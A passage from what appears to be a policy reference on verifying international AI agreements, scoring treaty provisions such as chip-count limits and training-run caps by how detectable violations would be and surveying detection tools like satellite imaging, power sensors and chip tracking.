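| Phases of the weapon's life that the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Independence of the inspectors | Not stated |
| Provisions for national technical means | Not stated |

START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82. The ranking depends partly on the weights, and users can change them in an accompanying online tool to see how it changes.

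The score measures verification intensity, so START I's 58.69 does not mean that the treaty had a 59% chance of success. The INF treaty had the third-highest score and still ended amid accusations of cheating. Each score also covers a whole treaty, which creates the averaging problem that dividing the text into provisions is supposed to solve.

Miars and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but that politics explained the exceptions better than the weapons' risk did. Most of the highest-scoring agreements were between Washington and Moscow, where both sides had equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. This complicates forecasting because the same political balance may also have made both governments more willing to comply. If so, some of the apparent benefit of inspections would come from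 the relationship between the parties.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues scored 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 on a simpler four-level scale. The highest level is verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. The second is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. The third is consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding mechanism. The lowest is no oversight, which applies to nearly 40% of the treaties.

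The top level of their scale is broader in practice than its definition suggests, because it includes New START, under which the two parties inspected each other without an independent body. The scale also has no obvious place for a treaty that relies on satellites alone. Of the four classes used here, "inspected" therefore covers visits by the other side as well as by an international agency, and "remotely observed" is a separate class.

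*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, grades the verifiability of five families of AI agreement. It rates example agreements twice, first as if states implemented them immediately and then after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
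| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

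The political limitation in the first two rows is that the sending state must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse what it receives. The five-year figure assumes that governments make the effort. If they do not, the answer for data centres could still be "no" in 2030.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and the treaty may have to cover that work. A treaty that exempted military computing might be easier to verify than the table implies, but it would also achieve less.

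A fourth scale, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates individual verification tools on feasibility and on how soon they could be ready. Human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, has a feasibility rating of "high" and could be ready in less than a year.

### The six items

This reference's scale scores one provision at a time. Its access criterion draws on the Uppsala score, and its readiness criterion draws on the two sets of ratings that allow for future tools. The footprint and distinguishability criteria cover the two respects in which a missile silo is easier to check than a fermenter. The timeliness criterion reflects Coe and Vaynman's point that a violator who can succeed quickly is harder to deter.

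| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Footprint:** how much trace a violation leaves | Ideas or computer files only | A few people, or a little ordinary equipment | A site, purchase records or power use that a determined search could find | A large installation visible from outside |
| **Distinguishability:** how well checkers can tell a violation from permitted activity | No difference they could detect | Differences that a violator could easily disguise | Differences that experts could measure | Differences that any inspector would notice |
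| **Precision:** how clearly the text draws the line | No definition | General wording only | A defined object or number, with some terms unsettled | A number and a counting rule that both sides would apply alike |
| **Access:** what the text obliges a party to show | Nothing | Regular reports, specific enough for others to disprove | Reports, plus visits that the party can block or that cover only declared sites | Reports, plus continuous or short-notice visits to any relevant site |
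| **Timeliness:** when discovery would probably come | After the violator has what it wanted | Earlier, but too late for a useful response | In time to reduce the gain | In time to stop the violation |
| **Readiness:** whether the necessary tools exist | No known method | A method that needs several years of development | A method that could work within about two years | A method in use today |

Scorers should judge distinguishability by the evidence the treaty lets checkers collect. Experts with instruments on site might be able to identify a forbidden computation, but that doesn't help if the treaty allows only satellite photographs.

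The draft contains examples of almost every level of precision. Its training cap deserves a 3 because it requires developers to count either the total operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher. The provision for "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales gets a 1. The research ban covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, and a committee decides what those words mean. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the same draft, takes no position on where the boundary should lie.

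Careful drafting can make a vague obligation more precise. Nobody could prove that a laboratory was seeking to build superintelligence, because that depends on its intentions. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the training limits is therefore presumed to have this aim. The forecaster can then score the training limits and ignore intent.

But wording a provision precisely doesn't improve the evidence of compliance. Finke makes a similar point about the conditions for ending an AI agreement, which can be unambiguous even when nobody can produce evidence that all the parties trust. A cap of exactly 10²⁴ FLOP is clear even if inspectors can't measure computation.

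A party's access score depends partly on whether it can block inspections. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year on each party's territory, and a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. The council has to agree by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Their access score for suspected sites should therefore be 2, while a party without a seat on the council could get 3.

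A provision can score low on timeliness even if discovery of a violation is nearly certain. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, long before the 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors. Detection would have to happen while someone was still building the cluster or buying the chips. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a provision that lets inspectors investigate building sites would score much higher on timeliness than one that relies on signs of training.

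### Why the scores should not simply be added

Adding up the item scores, for a maximum of 18, can rank an unenforceable provision above an enforceable one. Suppose a treaty with generous inspection rights bans developing a certain kind of algorithm. The ban scores 3 on every item except distinguishability, where it scores 0 because inspectors can't tell forbidden work from permitted work. Inspectors couldn't enforce this ban, but its total is 15. A provision that scores 2 on every item totals only 12, even though inspectors could probably enforce it.

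Adding the scores doesn't work here because an inspection succeeds only if every step does. Inspectors must find the site, get inside and recognise what they see. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 90% and 5%, and success at each is independent of the others, the inspection works about 4% of the time. The average of the three figures is 62%, which greatly overstates the chance of success.

Using the lowest item score as the provision's score avoids this error, giving the first provision 0 and the second 2. But this rule discards too much information. A provision with one zero gets the same score as a provision with six, although negotiators might fix the first by redrafting a single sentence. The score also depends heavily on one judgment, which is risky when two people may score the same text differently.

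The lowest-item rule is also too harsh because it lets a low score for one method of checking decide the result even when another method would work. A whistleblower may expose a laboratory that satellites would miss. The rule used here therefore gives only certain items a veto and treats separate methods of detection as alternatives. The forecaster should still report the lowest score next to the class, so readers can see what is most likely to go wrong.

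### Combining several checks

If the checks are independent, a violation escapes only by escaping every one of them. With detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ over the same period, the chance that at least one check succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose satellites have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden data centre within a year, supplier records a 20% chance and whistleblowers a 10% chance. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, so three rather weak checks together have about a 50% chance of detecting it.

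The checks on an AI treaty would probably not be independent, because one decision about where to build a data centre can defeat several of them at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections with satellite images and public information, but warns that these methods would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data centre is technically feasible for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably miss it except in very shallow or calm water.

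Suppose half of all violators hide so well that none of the three checks can find them. Against the other half, the checks succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Their average success rates across all violators are still 30%, 20% and 10%, but together they catch 81% of the second half, or about 40% of all violators. In the extreme case, where the two weaker checks find only violators that satellites would also have found, the total is 30%.

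Even 40% may be too high, because violators choose how to hide. A state that knows which sites escape detection will use them, and its chance of being caught could then be close to zero. The forecaster should estimate the chance of detection for the best hiding method the state could realistically use. For underwater sites, the estimate should account for the cost and difficulty of building and maintaining them, which are much greater than for a data centre inside an ordinary industrial building, according to the underwater study.

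Some checks also depend on others to start them. Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires credible information about a suspected site, so inspectors may visit only because a satellite image raised suspicion. If satellites flag 30% of hidden sites and inspectors confirm 80% of those, the two checks catch 24% of hidden sites. The formula for independent checks would wrongly give 86%.

### From scores to classes

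The class depends mainly on footprint, distinguishability and access. Counting 2 and 3 as high, the forecaster takes the first row that fits:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inspected | Footprint, distinguishability and access are all high |
| Remotely observed | Footprint and distinguishability are high, but access is low |
| Self-reported | Neither row above fits, but the text requires at least regular reports (access of 1 or more) |
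| Unchecked | Everything else |

A provision that scores 0 on distinguishability counts as unchecked whatever its other scores, because visits and reports can't show whether a party has complied.

Provisions from older treaties illustrate the classes. The ballast tanks that MARPOL required were large, easy to recognise and open to inspectors in any port, so that rule belongs in the inspected class. SALT I's freeze on missile launchers was remotely observed, because satellites could check it without on-site inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty's limit on the number of battleships was also remotely observed, but its tonnage limit was self-reported, because rivals depended largely on what a ship's owner declared. The Biological Weapons Convention belongs in the unchecked class, since its reporting is voluntary and a weapons programme can look like ordinary biology.

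Poor precision makes it harder to tell whether parties kept a provision, and poor timeliness weakens deterrence. Both are reasons to adjust the base rate later, but neither affects the provision's class.

If a provision scores 0 or 1 on readiness, the forecaster should rescore it using only existing tools and keep it in the resulting class, which may be lower, until the missing tool arrives. For example, a rule on data-centre computation might be only self-reported until inspectors could verify what chips were doing, then move to the inspected class. If the verification tool took three years to arrive, a five-year forecast would have to cover three years in the self-reported class and two in the inspected class.

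The draft gets around this problem in Article VII, which requires the operator to switch off a cluster when the technical body can't verify what it is doing. Inspectors then confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable even where other monitoring leaves doubts. A treaty with such a clause can score high on readiness today, because inspectors already know how to check that a building is drawing no power. But the clause works only if governments leave expensive hardware idle, perhaps for years, and the pressure to abandon the shutdown would grow with the value of the chips. If a forecaster thinks the parties would waive the shutdown, the provision should get the lower readiness score.

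## Scoring chip-count limits and training-run caps

A chip-count limit and a training-run cap score very differently, though both depend on hardware. Inspectors can already count the chips in a building they know about, but nobody has yet shown in a working data centre that an outsider can reliably tell what those chips are computing. The scores below come from applying the six items to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They are judgments made for this report, so each comes with a range that another careful scorer might choose.

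### Chips that a state has declared

To check declared chips, inspectors compare the serial numbers in the state's register with those on the chips in the racks. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes that inspectors install security cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed between visits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plainer account of that study from March 2026, compares the visits to nuclear inspections under START and says they could begin almost immediately.

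Suppose a state secretly moves 100 chips out of a declared building. The removal leaves empty slots and listed serial numbers with no matching chips, but nobody could see this from outside, so footprint scores 2. Distinguishability scores 3 because an inspector with a list needs no special skill to notice that a rack is missing. Distinguishability would drop to 2 if inspectors also had to test whether the remaining chips were genuine.

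Precision scores 2. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI computations, but according to a note in the text, an annex would have to be more exact. The parties would also need a rule for converting other chips into H100-equivalents. Access scores 3 because inspectors have continuing access to the declared sites, which are the only sites that matter for this provision.

Timeliness depends on how often inspectors count the chips. A stolen set of 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a monthly count would expose the theft before most of the run was done. A thousand stolen chips, however, could finish the run between monthly visits. Timeliness therefore scores 2 with monthly visits and 3 with cameras or resident inspectors. Readiness scores 3 because the tools are ordinary. The provision belongs in the inspected class because footprint,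 distinguishability and access are all high.

### Chips that nobody has declared

A register can be accurate and still leave out chips kept somewhere else. Verifiers can look for those chips by tracking them from the factory or searching for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking, partly because several small data centres can work together as one and few companies make the hardware.

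Koopmanschap and Barten describe a concentrated chip industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could record each new chip and follow it to a declared site. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

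Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that verifiers could also trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

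Large data centres are the easiest to find by searching for buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 it resembles ordinary air conditioning. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than this program did.

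Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady 10-megawatt load is easy to spot, but it could also come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly check every data centre above 10 megawatts, but they could hardly check every one above 0.1.

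All these figures assume that owners aren't trying to hide facilities. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten say verifiers can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Verifiers would therefore want to combine sources. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and group them by the cooperation each requires:

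| Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| The suspected state admits inspectors | Visits to data centres, to chip factories and to AI developers |
| Chipmakers build in special features | Location tracking, automatic reporting of forbidden use |

Most of the methods in the first two rows have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan its nuclear inspections, and under the Blue Lantern programme American officials check the buyers of exported arms before and after shipment. These precedents show that governments know how to run such checks, but not how often the checks would find a hidden cluster.

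Location tracking is less mature. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. A reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick one must have come from nearby. Scher and Thiergart identify the weak point as the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and today's chips probably can't protect the key from a well-resourced state.

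Large and small hidden clusters need separate scores. A cluster of 10,000 or more chips scores 3 on footprint and 2 on distinguishability, since experts can usually recognise its cooling. Access is 2 for the United States and China because they have a veto, and 3 for other parties. Timeliness is only 1 because 10,000 H100s at full speed reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so checkers would have to find the site before it started work to stop the first run. Readiness is 3. The provision is barely in the inspected class, and it would drop to self-reported if the owner could disguise the building well enough to lower distinguishability to 1.

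Smaller hidden clusters score 1 on both footprint and distinguishability. Access is again 2, but inspection rights are little use when inspectors don't know which building to visit. Timeliness is 1 because checkers may never find a small cluster, even though it takes longer to finish a banned run. Readiness is 1 because no existing method reliably detects clusters this small. The provision therefore counts as self-reported.

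Factory tracking would gradually improve this last set of scores. If inspectors had a record of every new chip, a hidden cluster of new chips would leave a gap in the records, and footprint would rise to 2. Older chips would not be in those records, so distinguishability should stay at 1 until those chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

### Why counting chips doesn't settle the training cap

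A chip count measures capacity at one moment, whereas a training cap limits computation added up over weeks or months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns American export rules, gives a formula for getting from one to the other:

Computation = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days. At 40% utilisation they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the draft's cap, and at 35% they perform about 0.91 × 10²⁴, just under it. The operator supplies the utilisation figure, and a small error in it would change the verdict.

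The formula also does not show what the operations were for. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so even a perfect chip inventory shows only how much training could have taken place.

Operators can also divide a run among sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips at different sites could carry out a large run together. Companies that aren't hiding a run prefer a few big data centres, but a state breaking a treaty would have good reason to accept the inconvenience of spreading out the work. Monitors might therefore have to watch fairly small facilities. Software that recognises training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

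One response is for auditors to confirm how a data centre used nearly all its chip-hours. If they can, they can show that too few are left for a banned run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s at full speed. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If auditors confirm 90% of these, the remaining 72,000 are far too few for the run, but the unconfirmed hours from four such months would be enough.

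In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same run would use 0.4% of one month's chip-hours, so auditors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the work to rule it out. A low cap is therefore hardest to check in large data centres, where inspectors can count chips most easily.

### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, says verifiers must confirm that an operator's declarations are accurate and the declared work is permitted, and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, network taps, power meters and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

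Any one of the six layers could in principle verify compliance if governments built it in full. However, Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially. The three that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The simplest evidence is a record of what the chips did. Cloud companies already keep logs and bills that show which customer used which machines and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes auditing these records, and notes that providers would have to share data, since a customer could otherwise split its use among several companies and stay under the limit at each. But the operator produces the records, so if it or the government it answers to is violating the treaty, they are only a declaration that someone else still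 has to check.

Partial re-execution checks whether a declaration is true. The verifier picks some of the declared jobs at random and runs them again in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the arithmetic. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier tests k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

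1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 tests give a 96% chance of selecting at least one false record, which makes the accounting problem look much easier. If a banned run took up 0.4% of a data centre's work, and its false records made up the same share of all records, about 750 tests would give a 95% chance. The number of tests needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

Re-execution requires the two governments to agree on a trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. The verifier also needs a rule for how closely the outputs must match, because AI computations don't always give exactly the same output twice. Re-execution can't detect work that the operator leaves out of the records.

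Network monitoring is meant to help detect undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) of everything that passes through. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the data and must produce them for the trusted data centre if challenged. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

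The gateway exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A working gateway is meant to stop the results of a banned run from leaving the building unnoticed, and would not directly prevent the run itself. The design also depends on someone physically guarding the site against hidden connections.

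Scher and Thiergart favour the blunter option of restricting the network. Chips that share a training run keep exchanging corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion internal numbers stored in two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a page of text is a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow external one could therefore still answer questions but would be nearly useless as part of a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this restriction needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

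### What the 2026 sensor tests found

Training also affects how much electricity the chips draw. About once a second in a large run, the chips compute intensively and then slow down to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls. A sensor outside the chip can detect this pattern without access to the model or the data.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that such readings could identify training if a state was determined to hide it. Several later tests are more encouraging. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, on model families that their program had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, using readings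 that the chips report once a second. Because an operator controls the machine that reports these readings, they sensibly checked the reported power against a household smart plug on one desktop computer.

Both methods did worse against some disguises they had not been trained to recognise. Detection fell as low as 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and 48% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp brought detection back to at least 98% by adding a second test aimed at that disguise, but a verifier may not know the next disguise in advance.

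Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the reverse approach, recording only the work an operator had declared and setting the monitor to flag anything that looked different. On one Nvidia H200 chip, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of hidden training, although it had been given no examples of training. In a day-long trial, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

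This is the best result so far for a check on known chips, but the method is far from ready for use in a treaty. The model was tiny by current standards, and the disguises didn't adapt to the monitor. The trial produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, of which less than half an hour was inference. Even if that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would generate more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine the readings before they could act on them.

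Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail without anyone noticing. If the reference recordings are wrong, it may miss hidden training while raising no false alarms on permitted work. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and keep testing the monitor with known examples of training. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so it would justify an investigation but not a finding of violation.

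A single meter for a whole site would be easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of such runs were still detected over a full day. In small-scale tests, disguised training also took 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. A violator would therefore have to use more chips or train for longer, which gives other checks more time to work. But the power data came from a model, and the study had no measurements from a real site with many chips.

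### Inspectors and insiders

Wasil and colleagues think data-centre inspections could detect a forbidden run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Inspectors might learn more by visiting the developer, where they could interview staff, read training records and perhaps review code.

Insiders may know about violations that sensors can't detect. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people who report fraud. Three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank paid $415 million to settle. But US law protects people who report to the SEC, while a government hiding its own training run would be trying to catch anyone who reported it.

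The number of insiders also matters. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within five years. The chance of at least one report is then 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. The 1% figure is invented, and people on a secret project influence one another, but smaller runs tend to need fewer people and so are less likely to leak.

Chips could also report their own activity. Some already have security features that might support this, but Baker and colleagues see severe problems with relying on them, including untrusted suppliers and older chips that owners might have to replace. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that would compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

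Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps and re-execution on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes its results, including the failures. The state of the tools in late 2026 is roughly as follows:

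| Check | Provision it helps with | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, serial numbers and cameras | Declared chips | Ready to use |
| Satellites, customs and financial data | Hidden chips | In use for other purposes, weak on small sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All | In use for other purposes, success rate unknown |
| Workload records | Training cap | Cloud firms already keep them, but verifiers can't yet confirm them |
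| Partial re-execution | Training cap | Pilot on one rack |
| Network taps | Training cap | Pilot on one rack, with a design for whole sites |
| Power sensors | Training cap | Tested on individual chips, simulated for whole sites |
| Bandwidth limits | Training cap | Proposal that uses mostly existing parts |
| Location tracking and reporting by chips | All | Proposal, with some of the security features already in chips |

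### How the threshold changes the score

Published proposals set very different caps. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, choose 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both choose 10²⁷. The next table gives the smallest hidden cluster that could reach each cap in 117 days at full speed, assuming one kilowatt per chip. Real runs are slower, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

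| Cap (FLOP) | Proposed by | H100s needed | Power | Footprint of a hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 100 | 0.1 MW | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 MW | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | None of the four | 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 |

Satellites become reliable at the site size that corresponds to a cap of about 10²⁶, so they could provide much of the verification for a treaty with a cap of 10²⁷. At 10²⁴, a hidden site would use about as much electricity as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

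The threshold also determines which research a forecaster can rely on. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for 117 days perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Their conclusion that states could eventually verify compliance therefore covers caps of roughly 10²⁵ and above, and it may not hold for a cap of 10²⁴.

As algorithms improve, negotiators would be pushed to lower the cap to keep a given ability out of reach. Suppose the computation needed for that ability halves every year (an invented rate). After five years, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³, and the hidden cluster needed to break it would shrink from 1,000 H100s to about 31. Inspectors who could only just verify compliance with the original cap would have little chance of verifying compliance with the new one.

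If the parties leave the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP instead, it stays as easy to check but prevents less each year. To slow this decline, the draft allows only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, which helps only if someone can check the techniques. A forecaster should estimate compliance with the cap as written and state separately whether the cap is still likely to serve its purpose. If the treaty schedules reductions, each year's cap needs its own scores.

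### How soon the tools could be ready

Estimates of how long verification tools will take to develop range from months to many years. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the great majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computation to become verifiable within five years of serious effort, while Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would take months. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a modest power meter is enough to make hidden training detectable and expensive.

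Some of this disagreement is about what counts as ready. A device could work in a laboratory next year and still be a decade from surviving an attack by a national intelligence service. The sensor tests of 2026 have weakened the case that power readings can't distinguish training at all. They are much weaker evidence against Scher and Thiergart's objection, which was about opponents with the resources of a state. Lucid's testbed could provide better evidence on that point if its attackers are skilled enough. Amodo builds this kind of equipment and hosted the chip that Kimpson tested, so confirmation from a group with no stake in the technology would be valuable.

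The pace also depends on money and political interest. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on such tools. The request does not guarantee funding, so a forecaster should wait for funded programmes before assuming the faster timetable.

For now, readiness for the training cap is best scored at 1, though 2 is defensible. The other scores must then reflect only existing tools. On declared clusters, footprint is 2, because a banned run leaves traces in power use and chip-hours that a determined search could find. Distinguishability is 1, though a scorer who gave full weight to the laboratory tests might choose 2, and one who expected a state to defeat every current tool might choose 0. Precision is 3. Access is also 3, because the draft opens every declared cluster to checks on its use. Timeliness is 1, because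 auditors usually read records after the event and a large data centre can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours.

Installing the tools would raise distinguishability to 2 and move the provision from self-reported to inspected. Timeliness would also rise to 2. A sensor can raise an alarm within seconds, but inspectors would still have to find the cause before cutting the power.

These scores cover only runs on declared clusters. A state could also break the cap by training on hidden chips, and the chance of catching it would then be the chance of finding the hidden cluster. Parties comply with the whole cap only if they run nothing forbidden on declared or hidden clusters. If a treaty capped training runs but not chip counts, nobody would have to declare any chips, so the forecaster should give the whole cap the same low score as hidden clusters.

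The final table gives each score with its range in brackets. It assumes that the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and that the parties would not enforce the draft's rule to switch off clusters nobody can verify. If they did enforce it, the training cap would be in the inspected class today. Precision and access depend on the treaty's text, so new tools don't change them.

| Provision | Footprint | Distinguishability | Precision | Access | Timeliness | Readiness | Class |
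|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips, now | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 3 (3) | Inspected |
| Declared chips, with tools | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (3) | Inspected |
| Hidden clusters of 10,000 or more, now | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 1 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | Inspected (or self-reported) |
| Hidden clusters of 10,000 or more, with tools | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (3) | Inspected (or self-reported) |
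| Smaller hidden clusters, now | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | 1 (0–2) | 1 (1–2) | Self-reported (or inspected) |
| Smaller hidden clusters, with tools | 2 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | 1 (0–2) | 2 (1–3) | Self-reported (or inspected) |
| Training cap on declared clusters, now | 2 (1–3) | 1 (0–2) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 1 (0–2) | 1 (1–2) | Self-reported (unchecked to inspected) |
| Training cap on declared clusters, with tools | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (3) | Inspected (or self-reported) |

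## Scoring research bans and deployment rules

Research bans and deployment rules restrict what people do, so a violation may leave nothing for an inspector to count. A researcher can develop a better training method on a handful of chips, and an operator can change how a model behaves by editing a page of instructions. The scores depend heavily on who breaks the rule and where the model runs, so both provisions need to be split into cases before scoring.

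### What the draft bans

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the treaty. It lists better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. A division of the treaty's technical body classifies restricted research as either controlled, which means it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited.

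Precision scores 1 because a training method that someone invents for drug discovery might improve a general-purpose model just as much, and because the division can change which methods are forbidden whenever it sees a reason to. If it published a detailed list of forbidden methods, precision would rise to 2.

The two clauses on chips should get their own score, because research on chips is much easier to check than research on algorithms. Aaron Scher points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that three companies supply the main chip-design software and a handful of factories make advanced chips. The factories receive the designs, and outsiders can take a finished chip apart to estimate its performance. A ban on chip research therefore scores at least 2 on every item and belongs in the inspected class.

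### How much hardware an idea needs

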